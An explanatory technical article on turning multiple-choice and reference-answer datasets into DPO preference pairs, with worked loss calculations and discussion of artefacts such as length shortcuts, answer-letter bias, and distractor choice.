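# Building rejected responses for preference optimisation from multiple-choice and reference-answer datasets, and the artefacts this can introduce

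## How a question dataset becomes preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled better. Training raises the likelihood of that response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of training a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as a standard stage in the open recipes for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

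A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response might be "Canberra" and the rejected one "Sydney". In training software, a pair is three pieces of text. *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for Hugging Face's TRL training library, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green".

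In the original procedure, the model answers each prompt twice and human labellers pick the answer they prefer. Labelling each pair takes time, and the finished data often contains little about why the labellers preferred one answer. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that only a few open preference datasets include human scores to justify the choice. Others contain only the pairs, with no indication of how much better the chosen response is.

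Datasets of questions with known answers are a cheaper source of preference pairs. A multiple-choice dataset lists several options for each question and marks one as correct; the wrong options are called distractors. A reference-answer dataset gives each question one correct answer, which may be a word, a number or a full worked solution, and no wrong answers. In both kinds, the answer marked as correct is called the gold answer. The Australian question has the gold answer "Canberra" and, in its multiple-choice form, the distractors "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth".

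Question datasets are attractive because they can supply preference pairs without anyone having to compare responses. The gold answer becomes the chosen response and a wrong answer becomes the rejected one. A question with four options yields up to three pairs, so 10,000 such questions yield up to 30,000. The reason for each preference is also clear. If the question asks for Australia's capital, "Canberra" is preferred to "Sydney" because it is correct, whereas two labellers might reasonably disagree about which of two condolence letters is better.

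Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only to reproduce the gold answer. Pötzsch and colleagues object that, for tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software), this never contrasts the correct call with a plausible incorrect one. DPO makes that contrast, but it needs a rejected response. A reference-answer dataset contains no rejected responses, and a multiple-choice dataset contains only the wrong options that someone wrote to test people.

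### What DPO computes

A language model assigns a probability to each token in a response, where a token is a word or part of one. The log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This sum is negative, and it is closer to zero for likelier responses. DPO uses four of these sums for each pair, one for each of the chosen and rejected responses under both the model being trained and the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent DPO run that used the starting model as the reference policy and summed log-probabilities over the whole response without correcting for length.

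The loss for one pair is:

```
m    = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log πref(y⁺|x) − log πref(y⁻|x)]
loss = −log σ(β · m)
```

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the model in training, and πref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy. The logarithms are natural. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. β is a positive constant set before training. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs.

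The margin m is how far training has widened the log-likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses beyond its value under the reference policy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) defines it the same way. The "rewards/margins" figure that Hugging Face's library logs is instead β times m, so at β = 0.1 it is a tenth of m.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 1/2, and the loss is −log(1/2) = 0.693 for every pair, whatever the value of β. For example, the frozen copy might give "Canberra" a log-probability of −2 (about 14%) and "Sydney" one of −1 (about 37%), making the wrong city more likely. If training changes the model's log-probabilities to −1 for "Canberra" and −5 for "Sydney", the gap goes from −1 to 4, which is a margin of 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is then −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. If training had gone the wrong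 way and produced a margin of −5, the loss would be 0.974.

The loss would also be 0.474 if both log-probabilities had fallen, to −3 for "Canberra" and −7 for "Sydney", because it depends only on the gap between them. DPO can therefore reduce the loss on a pair while the correct answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. According to Hugging Face's manual, the method typically works in practice by lowering the probability of rejected responses rather than raising that of chosen ones.

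Each training step moves the model in the direction that raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x), with a strength of β · σ(−β · m). The factor σ(−β · m) is 0.5 at the start. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.378 when the margin m is 5, and it does not fall to 0.01 until the margin reaches about 46. Pairs that the model orders wrongly, relative to the reference policy, therefore affect the update most, but a pair with a clearly positive margin continues to affect it for a long time.

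β controls how far the model moves from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, a margin of 5 already brings the loss down to 0.079, and there is little left to gain from going further. At β = 0.1 the margin would have to be 25 for the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put common practice between 0.03 and 0.1, though the LLM-jp-4 run used 0.5.

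The reason β has this role lies in the derivation. RLHF first fits a reward function R(x,y), a score for how much people like response y to prompt x. It then trains the model to maximise that reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to this problem and rearranged it to give the reward:

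```
π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
R(x,y)  = β · log[π*(y|x) / πref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)
```

π* is the best possible model, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, which puts the probability that a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains inside σ, once the model in training takes the place of π*, is β · m. The DPO loss therefore fits a model of labellers' choices, with the language model itself standing in for the reward function.

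Pairs from question datasets fit this derivation somewhat loosely. Human labellers sometimes disagree, which limits how large a margin the data supports. In a question dataset, the correct answer is always preferred, as "Canberra" is to "Sydney", so a pair taken alone has no best margin. The loss keeps shrinking as the margin m grows, and the length of training or the influence of other pairs determines where m stops.

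### Four sources of a rejected response

Rejected responses usually come from one of four sources. The table shows each source with a response it might produce for the Australian question.

| Source | Rejected response | Certain to be wrong? | Sampled from the model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distractor | "Sydney" | Yes, if the dataset is right | No |
| The model's own sampled answer | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | No, it needs checking | Yes |
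| A wrong answer written on purpose | "The capital of Australia is Melbourne." | Yes, if the writer kept to the brief | Usually not |
| Another model's answer | "That's Perth, on the west coast." | No, it needs checking | No |

Distractors need the least work. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built multiple-choice questions about when a model should call a tool. The options are to make the call, to ask the user for missing information, to admit that the available tools cannot answer the question, or to answer directly. The correct option becomes the chosen response and one wrong option, drawn at random, becomes the rejected one. (They trained with reward-aware preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that takes the same kind of pairs.)

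The argument for using the model's own answers as rejected responses is that its current mistakes are the ones worth suppressing. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe the basic method, which is to ask the model the question, use its answer as the rejected response, and use the gold answer as the chosen one. But the model may be right. If the question asks for Australia's capital and the model replies "It's Canberra", the pair sets one correct answer against another, and DPO trains the model against its own correct answer.

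A synthetic negative is a wrong answer written on purpose. One way to make one is to corrupt a correct answer. *LLaMa-SciQ* (2024) draws on MetaMathDPO, a dataset made by taking correct solutions to mathematics problems and corrupting an intermediate calculation in each. Ross and colleagues corrupted correct tool calls, for instance by deleting a required parameter or changing a value. *DiARC* (2026) deals with puzzles in which the solver has to infer a hidden rule from a few examples, and its rejected outputs look plausible but break the rule.

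The last source of rejected responses is a different model, often a weaker one. Pötzsch and colleagues kept the tool call in an existing dataset as the chosen response and had six small models attempt the same call, expecting them to make natural mistakes. Their checks establish only that an attempt differs from the reference call, and they acknowledge that some rejected calls may be valid alternatives. Two models can also write the whole pair without a gold answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 such pairs in the training of the open model OLMo 3. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses, and Qwen3-0.6B, about one fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected ones.

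The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the last column of the table. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained and off-policy otherwise, so the same text can be either. In *CroCo* (2026), for example, responses generated by aya-3B are on-policy when training aya-3B and off-policy when training EuroLLM-9B. Some researchers use "on-policy" more loosely. *P²-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the reference policy gives it a non-trivial probability, whoever wrote it. By that standard, the distractor "Sydney" would probably qualify. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing sources.

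Yamamoto and Kawahara sample responses from the model before DPO begins, so the responses become less typical of the model as training changes it. Pan and colleagues also study an online version, which replaces the rejected responses with fresh samples during training.

### Length, style and formatting

Ideally, a rejected response would differ from the chosen one only in naming the wrong city. Only the first row of the table meets this standard when the chosen response is the bare gold answer, "Canberra".

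Length is the number of words or tokens. Counted in words, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is six times as long as "Canberra". Style is wording and tone. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "Great question! That would be Sydney" differ in style, though both have six words. Formatting is layout and markup, so "Canberra" in bold type and "Sydney" in plain type differ in formatting. Yamamoto and Kawahara treat format and verbosity as parts of style, but it helps to keep them separate because a token count shows whether two responses are equally long, and there is no equally simple check for tone.

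An overlong rejected response does little harm in one pair, but it becomes a problem when the same difference recurs across the dataset. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training pairs but does not make a response better, and a spurious feature is an artefact if it comes from how the dataset was built. Suppose a builder uses one-word gold answers as the chosen responses to 10,000 questions and the model's full-sentence replies as the rejected ones. The rule "prefer the shorter response" then gives the right label for every pair without any knowledge of the subject, even though nobody decided that short answers are better. This rule is a shortcut, and DPO can use it to lower its loss because spurious features enter the reward difference alongside the ones that matter, as Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning*.

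Question datasets are prone to artefacts because the preference label comes from the dataset's answers instead of a labeller's comparison. When labellers compare two samples from the same model, either can win, so the model's habits of phrasing appear in both chosen and rejected responses. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts preference datasets by who wrote each response and how the label was set. Its scheme includes datasets in which one source always supplies the chosen response and another always supplies the rejected one. Pairs of a gold answer and a model's output have the same structure, so any consistent difference between the two sources, whether in the facts or in the use of emojis, is also a difference between chosen and rejected responses.

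Whether a difference is spurious depends on the task. Huang and Goyal give writing style as an example of a difference that is irrelevant in factual question answering. But if the prompt asks for a one-word answer, brevity is part of answering correctly. In tool calls, formatting can be most of the skill. In one pair that Pötzsch and colleagues print, the only difference is that the chosen call has "usd" and the rejected call has "USD", which a case-sensitive system would not accept.

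## What DPO learns from any difference between the two responses

The DPO loss takes in two responses and a label for which one is preferred, but not the reason for the preference. If the chosen response is right and short and the rejected one is wrong and long, a training step acts on both differences. How strongly each difference affects training depends on its average size across the dataset.

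### The first gradient step

Suppose a model scores each response with a weighted sum of a few measured features, such as correctness and length, and that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Theorists call this a log-linear policy. Training can change the weights but not the features. Let Δ be the list of feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses in one pair, and θ the list of changes in the weights since training began. The margin m is then θ·Δ, which means each weight change times the matching feature difference, added up. The DPO loss becomes −log σ(β θ·Δ), which is logistic regression on the differences. Each pair pushes on the weights as follows:

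```
push from one pair          = β · σ(−β θ·Δ) · Δ
push at the start (θ = 0)   = (β/2) · Δ
average push at the start   = (β/2) · μ
```

Here μ is the average of Δ over the dataset. The first step changes the weight of every feature whose average difference is nonzero, in proportion to that average. Suppose that, in the dataset that pairs one-word gold answers with the model's full-sentence replies, every reply is wrong and six words long. The average difference is +1 for correctness and −5 for length in words, so the first step moves the length weight five times as far as the correctness weight, in favour of short responses. Counting length in hundreds of words would shrink this ratio, but no choice of units would make it zero.

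A neural network has no such list of features, but its first step has the same form. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe each pair by the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response's. The contributions of any words the two responses share at the start cancel. For "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words cancel and the update comes only from the name of the city. For "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", nothing cancels, so the update also affects the choice between a bare name and a sentence.

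Sasaki and Sato measured this cancellation in five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In a representative pair, more than 90% of the entries in the gradient difference were near zero. For supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen response, the figure was between 4% and 20%.

### Where the weights settle

Later steps could in principle undo the first one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out where the weights of a log-linear policy come to rest. As long as β θ·Δ is small, σ(−β θ·Δ) is close to 1/2 − (β θ·Δ)/4. Putting this into the formula for the push and averaging over the data gives:

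```
average push  ≈  (β/2) · μ − (β²/4) · Σθ
at rest:         Σθ = (2/β) · μ
```

Σ is a square table. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of each feature difference (the second moments), and its other entries are the average products of two different feature differences (the cross-moments). The second term of the push grows with the weights until it balances the first.

The resulting theorem divides features into those that determine quality and those that are spurious. A spurious feature generally gets a nonzero weight if its average differs between chosen and rejected responses, or if its difference between the two responses correlates with their difference in quality. Moya and colleagues call the second case leakage.

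A case with two features shows both routes. Let the features be content and length, scaled so that the average square of each difference is 1. The average difference is 0.1 for content and 0.15 for length. The cross-moment is 0.2, so better content tends to come with greater length. Writing a for β times the content weight and b for β times the length weight, the resting point satisfies:

```
1.0·a + 0.2·b = 2 × 0.10
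0.2·a + 1.0·b = 2 × 0.15
```

The solution is about 0.15 for content and 0.27 for length. For a correct answer that is one unit better in content and one unit shorter than a wrong one, content adds 0.15 to β · m and length subtracts 0.27, leaving about −0.12. Training has therefore moved the model towards the wrong answer, relative to the reference policy.

If chosen and rejected responses are instead equally long on average, the right-hand side of the second equation is zero, and the weights are about 0.21 for content and −0.04 for length. Length still receives a negative weight because rewarding content also tends to reward length, and a small penalty on length offsets this.

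The length weight is zero only when the average length difference is 0.02, the cross-moment times the average content difference. Length can therefore accompany quality without gaining any weight of its own, as long as the content difference accounts for the length difference exactly. The word "generically" in the theorem covers this exception. An artefact in the data moves the average length difference away from 0.02.

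Collecting more pairs in the same way does not remove the spurious weight, because μ and Σ depend on how the builder made the pairs, not on how many there are. In a simulation, Moya and colleagues trained on between 200 and 50,000 pairs and tested on pairs in which the spurious correlation had the opposite sign. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on pairs like the training data but levelled off just below 50%, the score for guessing, on the reversed pairs. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about yes-or-no features such as the use of bullet points. They conclude that such a feature's power to predict the label depends on how often it appears in the chosen and rejected responses, not on the size of the dataset.

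A spurious weight causes harm when the correlation changes between training and use. If longer answers continue to be better, a preference for length does little harm.

### How far the result carries to real training

The resting-point equation assumes a log-linear policy and values of β θ·Δ well below 1. Moya and colleagues checked the second assumption in three simulated settings at β = 0.5. In one, it held throughout training, and the spurious weights ended up close to the predicted size. In the other two, β θ·Δ grew past 1 and the spurious weights ended up larger than predicted.

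Pairs from question datasets are likely to break this assumption, because their labels do not limit the margin and the weights may not converge. Sasaki and Sato analyse this case by assuming that a network's log-probabilities change linearly with its parameters. If some direction of parameter change orders every pair correctly, the overall update eventually turns towards the direction that maximises the smallest margin. If content differs by 1 and length by 4 in every pair, that direction gives length four times the weight of content. They caution that the linear assumption may not hold throughout the training of large models.

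Their analysis also implies some protection against shortcuts. A pair loses influence as its margin grows, so the pairs that a shortcut gets wrong become relatively more influential. When Sasaki and Sato added up the influence of 1,000 pairs on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most influential tenth accounted for 12% of the total after one pass through the data and 52% after three. A few pairs in which the right answer is longer could therefore limit how strongly the model learns to prefer shorter responses, but a dataset in which the gold answer is always shorter has no such pairs.

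For neural networks, Moya and colleagues report experiments rather than a theorem. They mixed the quality and spurious features using a random nonlinear function, then trained a small network on the output with DPO. The network ranked pairs about 70 percentage points more accurately when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. With the correlation reversed, it ranked only about a quarter of pairs correctly. The equation cannot predict the size of these effects, but it predicts the same pattern. The same pattern also appeared in a language model choosing between invented hotels, where adding ties to the training data reduced the effect.

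### Why both responses can become less likely

The feature weights determine how far the margin widens, but the correct answer can become less likely even as the margin grows, as the Canberra example showed. A response's log-ratio is the change in its log-probability since the start of training. Log-ratios of +1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as −2 and −7, yet the correct answer has become 2.7 times as likely in the first case and about one seventh as likely in the second. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling in Pythia-410M, a small open model, while the separation between the responses improves.

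This can happen because the two responses share parameters. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, and the log-probabilities respond roughly as follows:

```
change in log π(y⁺|x)  ∝  |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻
change in log π(y⁻|x)  ∝  g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²
```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives |g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative, so a small enough step on one pair does not narrow that pair's margin. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever the overlap g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². For example, if |g⁺|² is 1, |g⁻|² is 4 and the overlap is 1.5, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected one by −2.5. This could happen when the rejected response is similar in wording to the chosen one but much longer, since its gradient is a sum over more tokens.

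*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the loss. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the chosen response, as long as the chosen response keeps some probability. The loss also uses the logarithm of each probability, and the logarithm is steepest near zero. If the chosen response has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%, lowering the rejected response's probability by a small amount reduces the loss about four times as much as raising the chosen response's probability by the same amount. If the rejected response is at 1% and the chosen one is still at 40%, it reduces the loss about forty times as much.

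This argument shows that the loss allows the chosen response's probability to fall, but not that it will. DPO pushes equally hard on the two log-probabilities, in opposite directions, so explaining the fall also requires considering the overlap between their gradients.

Cho and colleagues then observed the decline when they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected one more sharply. The combined probability of the two responses also fell, and they infer that the model was shifting probability to responses in neither the chosen nor the rejected set.

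That inference is plausible but indirect. Any particular long response starts with a tiny probability, so its decline frees very little for other responses. A shift towards nonsense would also produce the same measurement as a shift towards good paraphrases of the chosen response. Cho and colleagues have more direct evidence from a toy problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each, where they could track every probability. In that problem, DPO failed to suppress some of the responses outside the training pairs.

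The decline also appears in less extreme training, and it tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four passes through the data. Of those that had become less likely after the first pass, 99.63% fell further in each of the next three. But the chosen response sometimes ends up more likely than it started. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, β times the log-ratio finished at about +2 for chosen responses and −25 for rejected ones, so the fall in the rejected responses accounted for nearly all of the gap of 27.

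Whether a decline in the chosen response's probability matters depends on where that probability goes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites an analysis by Razin and colleagues, who consider the effect "not necessarily problematic" and catastrophic only when probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning. The model is still right if "Canberra" loses probability to "It's Canberra", but if the probability goes to "Melbourne", training has replaced the rejected wrong city with another wrong one.

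Cho and colleagues propose a bounded version of the loss, which replaces the rejected response's current probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. Driving the current probability to zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount. With an equal mixture, they prove for a single pair that the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability, provided that the loss falls at every step. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a half-billion-parameter model scored 27.15 with the bounded loss and 25.25 with ordinary DPO, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.28 and 72.73. Each configuration was run only once, so the gaps could partly reflect chance. Ordinary DPO also improved on the smaller model's score of 23.03 after supervised fine-tuning, so a loss that lets the chosen response's probability decline can still produce a better model.

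A more common fix is to add a supervised term that trains the model directly on the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes runs in which this kept the chosen reward (the scaled log-ratio) between −0.072 and +0.052 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. The correct answer was no longer losing probability, but almost all of the margin still came from suppressing the wrong one. Cho and colleagues object that the supervised term can outweigh the DPO term. With β at 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1, it pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

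### Experiments that control correctness or plant a shortcut

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much DPO learns from correctness, which is what a builder expects it to learn from when pairing right answers with wrong ones. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B and built four sets of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each set. Its mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Right over wrong did best, but even training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones raised its score. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the quality of the reasoning, but the four scores alone show only that DPO was learning from something besides the final answer.

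In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious patterns in training data to compare supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. For each task they made one training set with the pattern in 10% of the examples and another with it in 90%. Some patterns were superfluous details, such as a date that appeared in correct answers but not in incorrect ones. Others narrowed the data, for instance by making every correct answer to a mathematics problem a number from 1 to 5. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on a wider range of questions. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, for the 10% training sets and then the 90% sets.

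| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: correct answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: a keyword in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage: a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
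| Questions on a passage: answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Two further writing tasks were too hard to be informative, with every average below 14%.

DPO held up well by this measure. Its accuracy in mathematics barely changed, and its largest fall in the table was 3 points, whereas supervised fine-tuning lost almost 36 points when most of its training answers were "no answer". Shuieh and colleagues nevertheless describe preference methods as more vulnerable in questions about a passage. Preference methods did have lower overall accuracy on those tasks, but the change in accuracy between the 10% and 90% conditions was smaller for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning in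 three of the four cases and about equal in the keyword case.

These results seem to conflict with the gradient argument. If a keyword appears in the chosen response and not the rejected one in 90% of pairs instead of 10%, DPO should initially push the model towards it about nine times as strongly. One possible explanation is that DPO changed the models very little. It ran for one pass through the data, whereas supervised fine-tuning ran for three with a learning rate almost seven times as high. On questions about a passage, DPO's accuracy at the 10% level was between 30.5% and 31.1% for all four patterns, as expected if the models had barely changed from the same starting point. Shuieh and colleagues do not report the untrained models' accuracy, which would show whether this explanation is right.

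Accuracy can also stay high when a model has learned a shortcut. A model that has learned to put a date in every answer still scores full marks if the rest of the answer is correct. Counting the dates would have revealed the shortcut, but Shuieh and colleagues report only how often the models were right.

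## Wrong multiple-choice options as rejected responses

A multiple-choice question already includes wrong answers, so a dataset builder only has to decide whether to list the options in the prompt, how to write out an answer, and which wrong options to use. These decisions determine how the chosen and rejected responses differ. In the examples below, the question about Australia has the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth.

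### Writing out the answer

| Form of the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | "B" | "A" |
| Option text | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
| Full sentence | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." |
| Explanation and answer | "Parliament has met in Canberra since 1927. The answer is Canberra." | "Sydney is the country's oldest city. The answer is Sydney." |

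An option letter identifies an answer only if the prompt lists the options. Without that list, DPO can learn only which letters to favour. When the options are listed, letters have the advantage that both responses are a single token, so neither can be longer or more polished than the other.

The drawback is that a letter's meaning changes from question to question. For one-token responses, the first DPO step raises the model's output score for "B", lowers its score for "A" by the same amount, and doesn't directly change the scores for "C" or "D". "B" may be wrong in the next question, so across a balanced dataset the changes to the letters' own scores cancel out. The remaining training signal teaches the model to match a letter to the right option. That helps on a multiple-choice exam, but no response in the data names Canberra, so the model may improve little on the same question without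 options.

Option text can be used as a response whether or not the prompt lists the options. If the prompt lists them, the model can copy one; otherwise it has to recall the city. Listing them may also make the model less accurate on questions with a different number of options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, found this in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for picking the correct option. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions with two, four or ten options, it scored 52.4%, 56.2% and 58.6% respectively on ten-option questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with DPO.

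A full sentence is closer to what an assistant would write, and its shared opening cancels in the first step.

Explanations are harder to include, because datasets rarely explain their wrong options. If a builder attaches an explanation only to the chosen response, that response is longer, and the model can learn to prefer length. Attaching the correct explanation to both produces a rejected response that contradicts itself ("Parliament has met in Canberra since 1927. The answer is Sydney."). The model can then learn to match the answer to the explanation without learning which city is the capital. Writing a separate explanation for Sydney avoids the contradiction, but the one in the table is a true sentence about Sydney's age, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole response, including that sentence.

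The chosen and rejected responses need to have the same form, whether that is a letter or a full sentence. If the chosen response is always a letter, but the rejected one is sometimes "A" and sometimes "The capital of Australia is Sydney," the pairs with a rejected sentence train the model to prefer bare letters over sentences as well as Canberra over Sydney.

### Uneven answer letters

The pushes on the letters cancel only if each letter is correct equally often. Let k be the share of questions in which a given letter is correct. If the builder draws the rejected option evenly from the three wrong ones, or uses all three, that letter's average difference between chosen and rejected responses is:

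```
k − (1 − k)/3 = (4k − 1)/3
```

This average difference is zero only when k is 1/4. It is 0.2 for a letter that is correct in 40% of questions and −0.2 for one that is correct in 10%. Correctness differs by 1 in every pair, so in a log-linear policy the first step favours the 40% letter a fifth as strongly as it favours the correct answer. On questions the model cannot answer, the letter may be the only usable feature.

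When language models write multiple-choice questions, they tend to spread the correct answers unevenly across the option positions. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C around 80% of the time in the three datasets that *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) examines. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), nearly all the models tested made D the correct answer too rarely. Asking for options without letters did not help, because the correct answer then moved towards the first position.

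Some datasets store the correct answer in a fixed position. In GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, it always comes first. If a builder forgets to shuffle the options, always preferring answer A would rank every pair correctly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) kept the stored order when putting these questions to people, who picked the first option 38.2% of the time, against 20.9% on datasets with shuffled options. The paper attributes the difference to position bias, but because the first option was always correct, 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy, and knowing some of the answers could account for it. The same ambiguity would arise in DPO, because the pairs would not distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for the correct one.

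Even with a balanced answer key, the code that picks distractors can introduce a letter bias. Suppose it always takes the first wrong option in the list. The rejected letter is then A in 75% of pairs, B in the other 25%, and never C or D. Each letter's share of chosen responses minus its share of rejected responses is −0.5 for A, 0 for B and +0.25 for C and D, so the model learns to avoid A.

Shuffling the options before drawing a distractor at random fixes both problems on average. Rotating the correct answer through all four positions, as *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* does for its evaluations, makes it appear in each position equally often. Writing out the option text does not replace shuffling or rotation if the prompt lists the options, because the model can learn to copy whichever option is listed second.

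Counting how often the trained model picks each letter will not reveal every dependence on position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates a preference for certain letters, which shows up in the pooled answers, from sensitivity to order, which shows up when reordering a question's options changes the model's answer. Correcting for letter preference roughly halved how much accuracy depended on which letter was correct, but barely reduced the number of questions whose answers changed after reordering.

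### Options that fail outside their list

Leaving the options out of the prompt removes option letters and positions from the training pairs, but it also makes some options meaningless. "All of the above", for example, no longer has anything to refer to. If it is usually the correct answer where it appears, DPO can train the model to favour the phrase regardless of the question.

The question may also depend on the list of options. "Which of these cities is farthest south?" has the gold answer "Melbourne" if the options are Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Without the options, a reader would assume the question covers all of Australia, and "Melbourne" would be wrong because Hobart is farther south. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier project, Nemotron-CrossThink, that filtered out "Which of the following" questions before converting the rest to an open format. A builder who wants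 prompts without options needs the same filter.

A distractor can also be correct, especially when a model writes extra distractors, because the most tempting wrong answer is close to the correct one and may mean the same thing. When Guo and colleagues had a model generate new distractors for 5,000 medical questions, 222 of the questions received at least one that meant the same as the gold answer. In one case, the distractor and the gold answer were "thiamine" and "vitamin B1". A pair made from them would train the model to prefer one name for the vitamin over the other. Guo and colleagues caught these cases with an automatic check for equivalent meaning.

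### One distractor, the hardest or all of them

Using every distractor gives the most pairs, but they are not independent. Three pairs from one question share a prompt and a chosen response, so 10,500 pairs may contain correct answers to only 3,500 questions. Unless the builder sets a limit, a question with eight options would also contribute seven pairs, while a question with four would contribute three. If pairs from the same question appear in both the training and validation sets, the validation score will partly measure memorisation of the correct answer.

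Drawing one distractor at random for each question gives every question equal weight, but the distractor may be one the model would never produce. Suppose someone had added "Potato" to the options, with a log-probability of −15 before training. DPO can lower it to −20 and gain a margin of 5, but this frees only about 0.00003% of the probability. Lowering "Sydney" from −1 to −6 gives the same margin and loss, and frees about 36%. Because DPO measures change from the reference policy, the absurd distractor starts with the same weight in the loss as the tempting one.

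Guo and colleagues directly tested how the choice of distractor affects training, though again with reinforcement learning. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, and kept only the correct answer and one distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it among its wrong answers. Then they trained two models with the strongest, a random or the weakest distractor, and tested them on questions with ten options.

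| Distractor kept, as judged by the model in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Weakest | 49.36% | 39.87% |

Avoiding the weakest distractor mattered far more than choosing the strongest, which beat a random one by less than a point. In this experiment the model saw both options and was rewarded for its pick, so a weak distractor made the question easy to guess. DPO has no guessing step, so the effects may differ in size there.

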